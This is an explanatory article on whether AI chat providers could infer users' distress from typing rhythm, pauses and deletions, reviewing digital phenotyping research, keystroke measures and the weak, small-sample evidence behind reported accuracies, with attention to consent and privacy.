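# Inferring distress from how people type to AI assistants: accuracy, consent and privacy

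## Digital phenotyping and the data a chat assistant records

Digital phenotyping means measuring a person's behaviour or health from data that their own phone, computer or watch records in ordinary use. Researchers have tried it with location traces, movement sensors, call logs, voice samples and typing, often to follow people with depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are another possible source of data. Some people who use them for homework, tax forms or recipes are in distress, and some of those never mention it. Distress here means a current state of psychological suffering, with or without an underlying disorder. A user might ask about a spreadsheet at four in the morning, typing slowly and deleting half of each sentence, and a provider that recorded those habits might detect distress the user hadn't mentioned.

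*Disclosure* here means a user saying in words that they are in distress, and *notice* means a provider telling users which data it collects or what it infers from that data. The awkward case is when a provider looks for distress without notice in a user who has said nothing about their state of mind.

### Where the idea came from

The term "digital phenotype" is slightly older than the practice of digital phenotyping. In biology, a phenotype is an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes. In *The digital phenotype*, Jain, Powers and colleagues (2015) asked whether the ways people use technology could help to diagnose certain conditions or predict their course, and whether doctors could link clinical records with a person's online behaviour. AJMC's *Digital Phenotype Could Change Healthcare* described the new term as a catch-all for the health data that people leave behind on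 the internet, on social media and in other technology.

The term "digital phenotyping" followed within a year. It appeared in the title of *Harnessing Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping to Enhance Behavioral and Mental Health* (Onnela and Rauch, 2016), which went online in January. *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry* (Torous, Onnela and colleagues, 2016) followed in May with the definition that later writers quote, the "moment-by-moment quantification of the individual-level human phenotype in-situ" from smartphones and other personal devices. It distinguishes this from the "digital phenotype" of 2015. It also presents Beiwe, a smartphone platform for medical research, and a plan to try it on patients with schizophrenia. The method therefore started with people who already had a diagnosis, whereas an assistant's provider doesn't know most of its users and has no medical records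 to start from.

Torous and colleagues also distinguished active from passive data. Active data need the subject to take part, as with a survey or a requested voice sample. Passive data, such as GPS traces and call logs, arise without the subject's direct involvement. Psychologists had long gathered active data in daily life through ecological momentary assessment, which asks people to report symptoms and behaviour close to the moment they occur. Traditional versions made patients carry an extra device, and with pencil and paper many people filled in missed entries afterwards. Passive data avoid both problems, but someone who reads a question about hopelessness can see what the asker wants to know and can skip it or lie, and passive collection takes away that chance.

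A chat message is hard to classify as active or passive data. The user writes it deliberately, but to get help with a spreadsheet, for example, not to have their health checked. As a measure of distress, the message is therefore about as passive as keystroke timing.

Typing was part of digital phenotyping from early on. *Digital Phenotyping* (Insel, 2017) listed keyboard interaction as one of three sources of data, beside phone sensors and voice. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, was then working at Mindstrong Health, a company trying to commercialize the method. His case for passive measurement was that clinicians miss a great deal. In a study he cited, 14 practitioners relying on clinical judgement alone detected the decline of only 21.4% of 70 patients whose symptoms had worsened. His diagram links keyboard interaction to reaction time, attention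 and memory, and sentiment to voice and speech. On that scheme typing measures cognition first, so inferring distress from slow or erratic cognition needs its own evidence. Insel also conceded that no study could yet show whether better measurement led to better outcomes, and that research so far had involved only consenting participants.

### What reaches the server

An assistant could draw on three layers of data: the words, the typing, and the pattern of use across an account.

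Inferring distress from the words of a user's messages is content-based detection. Typing data consists of keystroke dynamics, meaning the timing of key presses, the pauses between them and the corrections. *Digital health data-driven approaches to understand human behavior* lists typing and scrolling patterns among the usual data for digital phenotyping, and notes that some researchers use the term only for passive data. Account-level patterns include the time of day someone writes, how long a session lasts and how many days pass between sessions. Typing and account-level patterns together make up interaction telemetry, the record of how a person uses a service rather than what they write in it.

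The words and the account patterns reach the provider by default. When a user presses Send, the browser or app transmits the finished message, because the server has to process it to answer. The server can log when each request arrives, and from a series of arrival times the provider can work out the hour of use, the length of a session and the gap between the assistant's reply and the user's next message. That gap is a crude measure of typing speed, because it also includes reading, thinking and time away from the keyboard. The server doesn't ordinarily receive sentences the user deleted before sending, or the timing of pauses during typing.

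OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in June, lists prompts and uploaded files, the date and time of each request, times of access, time zone, device details and the features a person uses. It also lists "how you interact with our Services", a phrase that a September revision of OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) keeps. That phrase is broad enough that it could cover key timing, which is not listed by name.

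To record the typing layer, a provider has to put extra code in the app or web page. *Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, describes a product from the internet company Cloudflare that uses such code to tell people from bots. InfoQ (2026) covered its introduction in August. Cloudflare adds a small script to a customer's web pages as they pass through its network. The script detects pointer movement, keyboard activity and changes of focus, holds the events in memory and sends them at regular intervals. Programs on Cloudflare's servers then cross-check them, for example by testing whether keyboard events occur only while a text field is active. The script records the timing and rhythm of typing but not which keys the visitor pressed.

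So a company can collect typing rhythm without the text, at scale, on pages whose owners only had to switch the feature on. But the feature is designed to detect bots and would be less suited to detecting distress. A recorder that ignores which key was pressed would presumably miss deletions, unless it marked the backspace key separately. Elmore and Wolters also write that Cloudflare does not tie the signals to user accounts or lasting profiles, which anyone looking for a change in one person's typing would need to do. They don't name any chat assistant that uses the product.

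Typing data may also reach a server as a by-product of another feature. In a Hacker News discussion about the checks that ChatGPT runs on its visitors, MyNameIsNickT, who claimed to work on "Integrity" at OpenAI, said the checks protect against bots, scraping and fraud, and did not mention key timing. Another participant, who reported inspecting the browser's network traffic, said the page did nothing at each key press except generate autocomplete suggestions. A forum comment is weak evidence about any one product, but any autocomplete feature that runs on a server needs the unfinished draft. A series of drafts with arrival times is a rough record of typing, including deletions.

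Privacy policies don't reliably show which companies collect typing data. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the data it gathered from users of its assistant. DeepSeek removed the item in February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged*. The company said it had never collected such data in any country and had included the clause prematurely, while still designing the service, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). If that is true, DeepSeek's policy disclosed collection that wasn't happening. Another provider could collect keystroke data under a policy so vague that no user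 would realise it covered their typing.

### Distress, diagnosis, suicidal risk and vulnerability

Even if a provider did record all this, and a model trained on it performed well in a study, the condition the model detected would depend on what the researchers had set out to predict. It is easy to cite a study of one condition as evidence about another.

Distress can come and go within an evening. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that someone meets the criteria for a disorder, which usually include symptoms lasting days, weeks or longer. A grieving person can be distressed without having a disorder, and a person with bipolar disorder may be well for years, or manic and delighted. Suicidal risk is the chance that someone will try to end their life within a given period. It rises with distress and with several diagnoses, yet most people with depression never attempt suicide, and some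 people who do have no diagnosis on record. Vulnerability means being more easily harmed, for example through age or illness, so a thirteen-year-old is vulnerable even when happy.

A model that separates people with bipolar disorder from people without it may have learned a lasting difference between the groups, perhaps even a side effect of medication. It could score very well in the study and still be useless for detecting whether a particular user is worse tonight than last week.

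Most of the work concerns disorders and their symptoms. Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, reviewed 65 studies that relied on phone sensors alone, with a median of 52 participants. In their table of conditions, 18 studies looked at depression (16 in their abstract), 10 at bipolar disorder, 9 at stress, 8 at schizophrenia, 7 at anxiety and 2 at general well-being. Of these, stress and well-being are closest to distress as a passing state. The table has no row for suicidal risk, but *Issues and opportunities of digital phenotyping* reviews the method as a way to protect young people from suicide. That review covers repeated surveys as well as phone sensing, so support for the combination can't be taken as support for passive data alone.

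### Reference measures and error rates

Researchers test a prediction by comparing it with a reference measure, usually a questionnaire score or a clinical interview. One of the most common questionnaires is the PHQ-9, or Patient Health Questionnaire. It asks how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered the person over the past two weeks, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. Researchers often treat 10 or more as probable depression, though a score is not a diagnosis. Trained interviewers score clinician rating scales, such as the Young Mania Rating Scale. Short mood surveys, which people answer on their phones once or several times a day, record how they feel at about that moment. Among the 65 studies that Dumas and colleagues reviewed, 41 used validated scales, 18 used repeated mood surveys and 9 used clinician-confirmed diagnoses (some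 studies used more than one).

The choice of measure limits what a model can learn. The PHQ-9 covers two weeks, so a model that matches its scores perfectly still could not identify which evening was bad. Mood surveys come much closer to measuring current distress, but people tire of answering them and may be least inclined to answer when they feel worst.

Another weakness of self-reports is that someone who hides their distress from an assistant may well hide it on a questionnaire too. Researchers would then record that person as not distressed and, if the model flagged them, count a correct alarm as an error. It is hard to know how often this happens because these people don't disclose their distress.

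Researchers use a few standard figures to report how well a model agrees with its reference measure. In a hypothetical study of 200 people, 50 are distressed according to the reference measure. The model gives each person a score, and the researchers flag everyone who scores above a cut-off.

| | Distressed | Not distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 120 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

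*Sensitivity* is the share of distressed people the test flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people not in distress whom it leaves unflagged, here 120 out of 150, also 80%. With the same model, raising one generally lowers the other. If the researchers lowered the cut-off, they might flag 45 of the 50 distressed people (90%) but leave only 90 of the other 150 unflagged (60%).

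The AUC, or area under the curve, sums up the model's performance over every possible cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of people not in distress whom the model wrongly flags. The AUC also equals the share of pairs, each made up of one distressed person and one other, in which the distressed person has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here, 50 distressed people and 150 others make 7,500 pairs, so a count of 6,375 would give an AUC of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

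An AUC of 0.85 means that, given one random person in distress and one who is not, the model scores the distressed person higher about 85% of the time. It does not mean that the model is right about 85% of people, and a provider has to pick a cut-off score before it can flag anybody. The AUC also does not give the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who really are in distress, because that depends heavily on the proportion of users who are in distress.

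## How typing rhythm, pauses and corrections become measurements

A key press produces two events, one when the key goes down and one when it comes up. Software on the user's device records the time of each, usually in milliseconds. It has to do this on the device because network delays vary by more than many of the differences researchers look for. Researchers then divide the events into sessions, discard implausibly short or long intervals, and reduce the rest to a few numbers, called features, which they can compare with a reference measure.

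### Recording and cleaning the key events

Key events are harder to record on phones than on web pages, because a separate keyboard program handles the touches and passes text to the app. The app used in *In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, Niemeijer and colleagues, 2022) had no access to the phone's default keyboard, so the researchers supplied another one and asked participants to type on it.

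In *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata*, Zulueta, Piscitello and colleagues (2018) gave people with bipolar disorder a phone with a keyboard called BiAffect. It recorded the time of each keystroke and the phone's movement, but no characters apart from backspace and space. The version that Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) used for *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates* also sorts key presses into categories, such as punctuation, autocorrection and suggestion. The keyboard in *Touchscreen typing pattern analysis for remote detection of the depressive tendency* logged where on the screen each press landed. These keyboards capture typing in every app on the phone, whereas an assistant's provider would see only what people type to the assistant, normally on a keyboard that the provider doesn't control.

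The rules for dividing up typing data also come from phone research and fit chats awkwardly. Zulueta and colleagues ended a session after 5 seconds without a key press, while Liu and colleagues ended it after 6 seconds or when the keyboard closed. In a chat, either rule would usually end the session each time the assistant answered, because the user stops to read. In *Assessment of cognitive function in bipolar disorder with passive smartphone keystroke metadata*, Ajilore, Bark and colleagues (2025) kept every interval under 96 seconds, to include gaps between sentences and conversations as well as between letters. Applied to a chat, that cutoff would count a good deal of reading time as typing rhythm.

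Data cleaning can exclude whole participants as well as individual intervals. Zulueta and colleagues enrolled 19 participants and analysed the 9 who provided at least four weeks of data. In *Keying Into Cognition*, Ross, Tulabandhula and colleagues (2026) excluded anyone with a median of fewer than 50 keystrokes a day, because sparse typing gave poor estimates of daily rhythm. If distress makes some people type less, such rules exclude some of the people the method is meant to identify.

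### A worked example

Suppose a user starts to write "im sad" but stops at "im sa", deletes "sa" and sends "im ok." That takes ten key presses before Send. In this invented record, times are in milliseconds and ⌫ is the backspace key.

| Key | i | m | space | s | a | ⌫ | ⌫ | o | k | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 0 | 200 | 380 | 620 | 800 | 2300 | 2480 | 4960 | 5160 | 5400 |
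| Released | 90 | 280 | 470 | 710 | 900 | 2390 | 2560 | 5060 | 5250 | 5490 |
| Time to next press | 200 | 180 | 240 | 180 | 1500 | 180 | 2480 | 200 | 240 | – |

Let pᵢ be the time of the i-th key press, rᵢ the time that key is released, and n the number of key presses. Ten presses give n − 1 = 9 intervals between consecutive presses.

| Feature | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold time | rᵢ − pᵢ | mean 90 ms |
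| Flight time | pᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ | mean 510 ms |
| Inter-key interval (dᵢ) | pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ | mean 600 ms, median 200 ms |
| Pause rate above 1 second | intervals over 1 s ÷ (n − 1) | 2/9 = 22% |
| Backspace rate | backspaces ÷ n | 2/10 = 20% |
| Autocorrect rate | autocorrections ÷ n | 0/10 = 0% |
| Variability (standard deviation) | √[Σ(dᵢ − mean d)² ÷ (n − 1)] | 778 ms |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ | 0.99 bits |
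| Sample entropy | −ln(a ÷ b) | 0.92 |

The inter-key interval is the hold time plus the flight time. Flight time can be negative because a fast typist often presses the next key before releasing the previous one.

Two pauses account for most of these results. This user otherwise types at about 200 ms per key, but the pauses make the mean interval about three times as long. Without them, the standard deviation would fall from 778 ms to 25 ms. Raising the pause threshold from 1 second to 2 would halve the pause rate.

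The intervals between keystrokes in real typing have the same lopsided distribution. Dinc, Kieser and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Heavy-Tailed Keystroke Dynamics with Eye Tracking Reveals Temporal Flexibility*, analysed 131,718 intervals from 55 students writing answers to physics problems. They kept intervals between 50 ms and 100 seconds. Most lasted a fraction of a second, but rare longer pauses were spread across the rest of that range, so they call averages and fixed thresholds fragile.

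Both kinds of entropy measure irregularity. In the formula for Shannon entropy, qₖ is the share of intervals in bin k. With bins for intervals under 300 ms, from 300 ms to 2 seconds, and over 2 seconds, the shares here are 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9. Shannon entropy would be 0 if every interval fell in one bin, and 1.58 if the three bins held equal shares.

Shuffling the intervals would not change their Shannon entropy, but it could change their sample entropy, which measures how often similar stretches of typing continue in a similar way. Ajilore and colleagues used sample entropy for typing. In this example, two intervals are similar if they differ by no more than 100 ms. Among the first eight intervals (the ninth has no successor), b = 15 pairs are similar, and in a = 6 of those pairs the next intervals are similar too. Other bins or tolerances would give other values, and nine intervals are far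 too few for either entropy to mean much.

Researchers then summarise the features over a session, a day or a week, which multiplies the possible measurements. *Exploring Age-Related Patterns in Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics Considering Temporal Variability* derives 43 features from only press times, release times and key types.

Inconsistent names also make typing measurements hard to compare. Ren, Chi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies for *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression* and found the interval between keystrokes called inter-key interval, inter-key delay and flight time. "Latency" is more confusing because studies use it for different intervals. In *The Influence of Emotion on Keyboard Typing*, Lee, Tsui and Hsiao (2015) measured it from the release of one key to the press of the next, and it averaged a little over 100 ms. In *Tapping into truth*, Braund, Bal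 and colleagues (2025) measured it from the press of one key to the release of the next, and it averaged about 302 ms. Because the definitions differ, these averages don't show that one group typed three times as slowly as the other.

### Why typing might reflect a person's state

Researchers have proposed a psychological explanation for most of these features. The results can contradict an explanation given in advance, so it deserves more weight than one chosen afterwards to fit them.

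The most intuitive link between depression and typing is psychomotor slowing, the slowing of thought and movement in some people with depression. Zulueta and colleagues hypothesised that it would lengthen the intervals between keys, and longer intervals were associated with higher depression scores in their patients. They also hypothesised that agitation, another symptom of depression, might make intervals shorter or longer, so neither result could have counted against that hypothesis.

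Braund and colleagues tested the psychomotor explanation directly, and wrote that nobody had done so before. They had 895 Australian pupils, aged 14 on average, copy a text on their phones as fast as possible for 30 seconds. The pupils' answers to a question about psychomotor symptoms did not predict the interval between key presses. This is only weak evidence against the explanation. The question covers both slowness and restlessness, whose effects could cancel out, and copying as fast as possible may hide slowness that shows in ordinary typing.

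The link between poor concentration and typing has somewhat better support. Zulueta and colleagues expected poor concentration to produce longer intervals between keystrokes and more autocorrected errors. Ajilore and colleagues hypothesised that irregular typing, measured as entropy, would reflect poor planning and impulsivity. They compared it with performance on the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people rearrange coloured balls on pegs in as few moves as possible. Among their 30 participants, 18 of whom had bipolar disorder, those with more irregular typing also timed their moves more irregularly (a correlation of 0.59). But typing entropy had no significant association with participants' average ratings of their own mood, so it may be a fair measure of planning but a poor measure of how bad someone feels.

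Studies disagree on whether people with higher mania scores make more or fewer corrections. Zulueta and colleagues found that they used backspace less, and suggested afterwards that mania weakens self-monitoring, so people leave their errors alone. But the same passage also describes someone who keeps deleting what they impulsively typed, which would raise the rate. Liu and colleagues had proposed in advance that backspacing might reflect rumination or impaired planning and error correction. They found higher mania scores in the group that deleted most, though that group had only nine people. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, links a high backspace rate in mania to weak inhibition. Poor self-control has therefore been used to explain both more and less deleting, so it does not explain either.

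Deleting can also be a good sign. *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker* (Nguyen, Leow and Ajilore, 2023) describes a study of multiple sclerosis in which patients who used backspace and autocorrect more had better cognition and milder symptoms, presumably because they noticed their mistakes.

Lee and colleagues tested whether arousal, meaning how excited or calm a person feels, affects typing. They played 63 emotive sounds to 52 students, who typed the same nine digits on a number pad after each sound and then rated their feelings. Students held the keys for 106.7 ms on average when highly aroused and 108.8 ms when calm. Arousal also affected the gap between keys, but this effect disappeared when the researchers put back 11 participants they had excluded for incomplete data. Typing accuracy did not change significantly.

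Even the effect of arousal on hold time is tiny. The difference between high and low arousal was about a quarter of the 8 ms by which the students' hold times fell during 40 seconds of practice before the experiment. Whether students felt pleasant or unpleasant made no significant difference to hold time, although Lee and colleagues had expected longer holds after negative sounds. If typing reveals only arousal, it could fail to distinguish panic from delight.

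Researchers have studied pauses longer than the other measures, mostly in work on writing. Dinc and colleagues describe three overlapping groups of intervals in students' typing, with medians of 0.16, 0.48 and 1.69 seconds, and tentatively link them to finger movement, finding words and planning. Their eye tracking showed that during intervals under about 0.4 seconds, students spent 84% of their viewing time on the answer they were typing. During pauses over about 17 seconds, they spent 23% on it and 51% on the graph in the question. Many long pauses are time spent looking at other material, and a chat user has the assistant's last answer to look at.

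### Where the measurement breaks

All these features assume that one key press produces one character, but much modern typing doesn't work that way. Predictive text inserts a whole word with one tap, often after a short delay while the user reads the suggestions, so someone typing efficiently makes fewer key presses with longer intervals between them. Autocorrect removes errors that would otherwise have needed a backspace and adds a few that the user then has to delete, so the backspace rate partly measures how good the software is. A research keyboard can mark both kinds of event, as BiAffect does, but a web page may only detect that the text has changed. On many Android phones, the browser reports the same placeholder code for most keys, so a script has to infer a deletion from the text getting shorter.

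With swipe typing, the user slides a finger across the letters of a word, so no letter has its own press and release, and hold and flight times don't exist. Dictation produces text without any typing, in bursts whose timing depends on the speech recogniser. People often paste emails, essays and code into chat assistants, which can add a page of text in an instant, so a program that divided characters by seconds would calculate an impossible typing speed. A user can also select three paragraphs and delete them with a single backspace, which counts the same as fixing one typo.

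Hardware also affects these measurements. Lee and colleagues measured hold times of about 108 ms on a desktop number pad, and Braund and colleagues measured about 79 ms on phones. The people and tasks also differed, but a user who moves from a laptop to a phone in the evening could easily seem to have changed. Many USB keyboards send data to the computer only about every 8 ms, an interval longer than the whole effect of arousal, although averaging over many presses can still reveal smaller differences.

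How someone holds the phone can affect their typing intervals more than their depressive symptoms do. In Braund and colleagues' models, typing with the right hand alone instead of both hands lengthened intervals by at least 0.15 on a transformed scale. Change in appetite was the only depressive symptom with a significant effect, and it shortened intervals by 0.02 for each point on a scale from 0 to 3. Switching from both hands to the right hand, for example to carry a bag in the left, would therefore change the measurement more than twice as much as moving from one end of the appetite scale to the other.

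Backspace rates vary just as much from study to study. Zulueta and colleagues report an average of 9.3% among people with bipolar disorder, while Liu and colleagues, using a later version of the same keyboard, report 14.5% among healthy participants. That gap is more than twice the difference Liu and colleagues found between healthy participants and those with mood disorders. It could come from the phones, the software or the people, so a provider that used a cut-off from either study would not know whether it applied to its own users.

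These problems are worse in short messages. In a ten-key message, each deletion changes the backspace rate by ten percentage points. Zulueta and colleagues averaged their features over a week, in which participants typed an average of 9,791 keystrokes. At 100 keystrokes a message, someone would have to send an assistant about 98 messages a week to provide as much data. Carlier and colleagues used a shorter window, pooling everything a participant typed within 30 minutes before or after each mood survey. An assistant that had to respond to a single message would have less data than either study.

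### What message times leave out

If the only timing a service records is when each message arrives, it can't compute any of the features in the worked example. The server receives "im ok." and a time, but not the deleted "sad". A gap of 26 seconds since the assistant's last answer could mean 20 seconds of reading and 6 of typing, or 2 of reading and 24 of hesitating and deleting.

The daily pattern of use survives. Zulueta and colleagues counted each participant's key presses in every hour of the day, once for a single week (u) and once for the whole study (v), and calculated the similarity of the two patterns:

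similarity = Σ uₕvₕ ÷ (√Σuₕ² × √Σvₕ²), summed over the 24 hours

A score of 1 means the week followed the usual daily pattern exactly. A provider could calculate the same score from message counts. Zulueta and colleagues expected unusual weeks to coincide with worse depression and mania, because both disturb sleep, but found no significant association with either. They suggested that eight weeks might have been too short to establish a personal baseline.

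An assistant's server can also roughly count typing sessions. Zulueta and colleagues found that higher depression scores went with more sessions, although they had predicted that people would type less when more depressed because they would withdraw socially. They suggested afterwards that lonely people might turn to their phones for low-risk contact. Their keyboard counted sessions in every app, but an assistant's server counts only visits to one service, so a fall in the count could mean that a user has withdrawn from everyone or has gone back to texting friends.

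## What typing studies find when they compare groups

Most typing studies compare people who have a disorder with people who don't, or people with high symptom scores with people with low ones. On average, the groups type differently, but the differences are small. Studies of about two dozen people report far larger differences than studies of several hundred, and the differences aren't always in the same direction.

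### Early work on laboratory keyboards

According to Carlier and colleagues, early studies used desktop keyboards to predict stress, depression and other emotions, and work on phone keyboards came later. Laboratories could hold conditions steady in ways that phone studies can't. For *Keystroke Dynamics Patterns While Writing Positive and Negative Opinions*, 50 computer science students wrote opinions using the same type of computer, keyboard and mouse. The researchers chose students of similar age because age affects typing, and they discarded the data of one who had entered random letters. Lee and colleagues' experiment with emotive sounds was also a desktop laboratory study.

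However, a student who writes a negative opinion on request may feel perfectly well. Stress and depression may also affect typing in opposite ways. Based on earlier research, Carlier and colleagues expected stressed people to type faster, hold keys for less time and use backspace less, whereas depression researchers have usually expected depression to slow typing. A program meant to detect any kind of distress would have to recognise both patterns, which could cancel each other out in an average.

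### The BiAffect studies

Much of the phone research uses the BiAffect keyboard. In its first study, Zulueta and colleagues analysed 64 weekly observations from nine people with bipolar disorder, eight of whom had at least four mood episodes a year. Trained staff interviewed the participants by phone each week for eight weeks and scored them on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale and the Young Mania Rating Scale. The researchers then fitted a model to seven measurements from the week before each interview.

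Those measurements accounted for 41% of the variation in depression scores, or 63% once the model also allowed for each person's usual score. When the average interval between keys rose by one standard deviation, the depression score was 2.9 points higher (95% interval 0.4 to 5.4), against an average score of 11.8. The corresponding difference was 2.7 points for autocorrections (0.9 to 4.5) and zero for backspaces (−1.5 to 1.5). It was largest for phone movement, which is not typing data, at 3.2 points (1.2 to 5.2).

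Zulueta and colleagues judged the model on the same 64 observations they used to fit it, though they describe this as prediction. With seven measurements and nine people, chance would produce some of the fit. In the mania model, the usual correction for the number of measurements lowers the share of variation explained from 34% to 26%.

Vesel, Rashidisabet and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of mood and aging on keystroke dynamics metadata*, let any adult in the United States with an iPhone take part. Of 250 active users who gave their age and gender, 147 completed the PHQ-8 at least once. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts, which the researchers left out because no clinician would be monitoring the answers. The 147 users completed 543 questionnaires, with a median of two each, and produced 86,541 typing sessions. The researchers applied each score to sessions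 up to two weeks away and interpolated between scores that were close together.

With that much data, Vesel and colleagues could compare the effect of depression with those of age and time of day:

| | PHQ-8 score of 20 rather than 0 | Midnight rather than midday | Aged 20 rather than 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical typing speed | 2.2% faster | 11.4% slower | 62% faster |
| Variability | 3.3% greater | 12.0% greater | 57% less |
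| Long pauses | 7.8% longer | 12.2% longer | 61% shorter |

Vesel and colleagues found that a depression score of 20, which indicates severe depression, was associated with a change of only about 7 ms in the typical interval between keystrokes, which is about 300 ms. Typing at midnight was associated with a change about five times as large, in the opposite direction. A score of 20 was also associated with 7.2% more autocorrections and 8% shorter sessions. The paper gives a 95% interval of 2.13% to 2.33% for the change in speed, which looks too narrow, since its significance test implies something nearer 1% to 3%. Vesel and colleagues conclude that the effects are likely small and may not be ready for clinical use.

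The researchers also found that differences between users accounted for 79% of the variation in typical typing speed across sessions, which leaves little for mood to explain.

Zulueta and colleagues found slower typing with depression, while Vesel and colleagues found slightly faster typing. The two results may be compatible, because Zulueta and colleagues used the mean interval between keystrokes, whereas Vesel and colleagues used the median and measured long pauses separately. Someone who types in quick bursts with long gaps between them would look slow by the mean and fast by the median.

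Liu and colleagues collected 2,948 daily backspace rates over up to four weeks from 101 people with mood disorders, mostly major depression, and 27 healthy people. A psychiatrist assessed every participant. Backspaces made up 16.5% of key presses among the patients and 14.5% among the healthy participants, but the difference in raw rates was not significant (P = 0.11).

The researchers then used a statistical model to sort participants into groups with low, medium and high backspace rates, averaging 11%, 18% and 27%. The medium group scored 2.3 points higher on the Hamilton scale than the low group (P = 0.008). Liu and colleagues conclude that the groups can help to distinguish people with and without mood disorder symptoms. But if a clinic treated a medium or high rate as a positive test, it would flag 66% of the patients and also 14 of the 27 healthy people (52%), all of whom were in the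 medium group. Liu and colleagues also used the participants' diagnoses to help choose the number of groups, so part of the match between groups and diagnoses comes from how the groups were made.

Being in the high group was not associated with depression scores. The estimate of its link to mania is very imprecise because the group had only nine people. Their odds of a higher rating for elevated mood were 16 times those of the low group, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 205.

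Ajilore and colleagues found the most striking group difference in the BiAffect work when they compared 18 people with bipolar disorder and 12 without it over about 17 days. The patients typed more irregularly, as measured by sample entropy, and the group averages differed by 1.28 standard deviations (P = 0.005). If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, that difference would give an AUC of about 0.82. Because the study included so few people, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 2.1 standard deviations.

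Irregular typing also went with more variable depression ratings (a correlation of 0.57), but not with average mood. It may therefore be a sign of instability or of the disorder itself. Ajilore and colleagues had too small a sample to check the effect of medication, so irregular typing could also be a sign of treatment. They couldn't check the effect of familiarity with smartphones either.

These four studies aren't independent confirmations, because they used the same keyboard and had several researchers in common. Zulueta and colleagues also recruited from the same long-running University of Michigan study as Ajilore and colleagues.

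### High accuracies from two dozen people

Other researchers have trained models to classify each participant as depressed or not. Mastoras, Iakovakis and colleagues (2019) reported an AUC of 0.89 in *Touchscreen typing pattern analysis for remote detection of the depressive tendency*. *Robust remote detection of depressive tendency based on keystroke dynamics* (2024) extended that work and reported 0.98, close to the perfect score of 1.

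| | Mastoras and colleagues | *Robust remote detection of depressive tendency based on keystroke dynamics* |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 24 |
| Typing sessions | over 34,000 | 23,264 |
| Reference measure | self-reported PHQ-9 | self-reported PHQ-9 |
| Validation | leave one person out | nested cross-validation |
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.72–1.00) | 0.98 (0.91–1.00) |

The number of sessions makes these studies look larger than they are. Each person has only one label, depressed or not, so a thousand more sessions from the same person would measure that person's typing more reliably but add no new example of depression. Mastoras and colleagues studied 11 people with "depressive tendency" and 14 without. Their model classified 9 of the 11 and 12 of the 14 correctly, so one more mistake among the 11 would have lowered the sensitivity from 82% to 73%.

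The cutoff for "depressive tendency" was also low. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 once, when they first opened the app, and those who scored 5 or more, the threshold for mild symptoms, went into the depressed group. Nobody scored above 15 out of 27, and everyone was under 40 and free of medication. Participants then typed for up to two months without answering the questionnaire again, so anyone who recovered during that time stayed in the depressed group.

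Mastoras and colleagues repeated the analysis with the more usual cut-off of 10. The AUC fell to 0.81, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.99, or from slightly better than guessing to almost perfect. They report 17 people in the depressed group and 8 in the other, but these numbers are evidently swapped, since raising the cut-off can't increase the depressed group from 11 to 17.

The researchers trained the model on 24 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested everyone, so they never tested the model on someone whose typing it had been trained on. But they compared three kinds of model this way and reported the best result, which tends to overstate how well the model works.

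Much of the accuracy came from how long people held down the keys. The median hold time alone gave an AUC of 0.85, with longer holds in the depressed group. But participants used their own phones, and with only 25 people, a few more slow phones in one group could produce much of the difference. The researchers checked whether age, education, gender or the amount of typing explained the grouping, but didn't check whether the phone model did.

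The 2024 study used nested cross-validation, which keeps the choice of model from inflating its measured performance. An inner round of tests is used to choose the settings, and an outer round measures performance on data that played no part in the choice. This only tests the model on new people if all of a person's sessions stay on the same side of each split. Even then, every round draws on the same 24 people, so a few unusual participants could change the result a good deal. If half of them were depressed, there would be 144 pairs of one depressed and one other person, and an AUC of 0.98 would mean that the model ranked about three of those pairs wrongly.

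Mastoras and colleagues calculated that a study to confirm their method would need at least 2,200 people, 88 times as many as they had, including 110 with depression.

Braund, O'Dea and colleagues (2023), in *Associations Between Smartphone Keystroke Metadata and Mental Health Symptoms in Adolescents*, cite similar accuracies, of about 90%, for earlier deep learning models trained on BiAffect data. One of those studies had 20 participants and, as Mastoras and colleagues point out, used each person's data for both training and testing.

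### A pooled estimate that rests mostly on Parkinson's disease

Pooling small studies can make up for their size, provided they measure the same thing. In *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues (2022) found 41 studies, 25 of which had enough data to pool. The sample was mostly patients with Parkinson's disease (3,791), with far fewer who had psychiatric disorders (374) or mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease (254).

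| | Parkinson's disease | Cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's | Psychiatric disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models pooled | 29 | 10 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | 0.85 (0.74–0.96) | 0.83 (0.65–1.00) |
| Specificity | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) | 0.82 (0.70–0.94) | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) |
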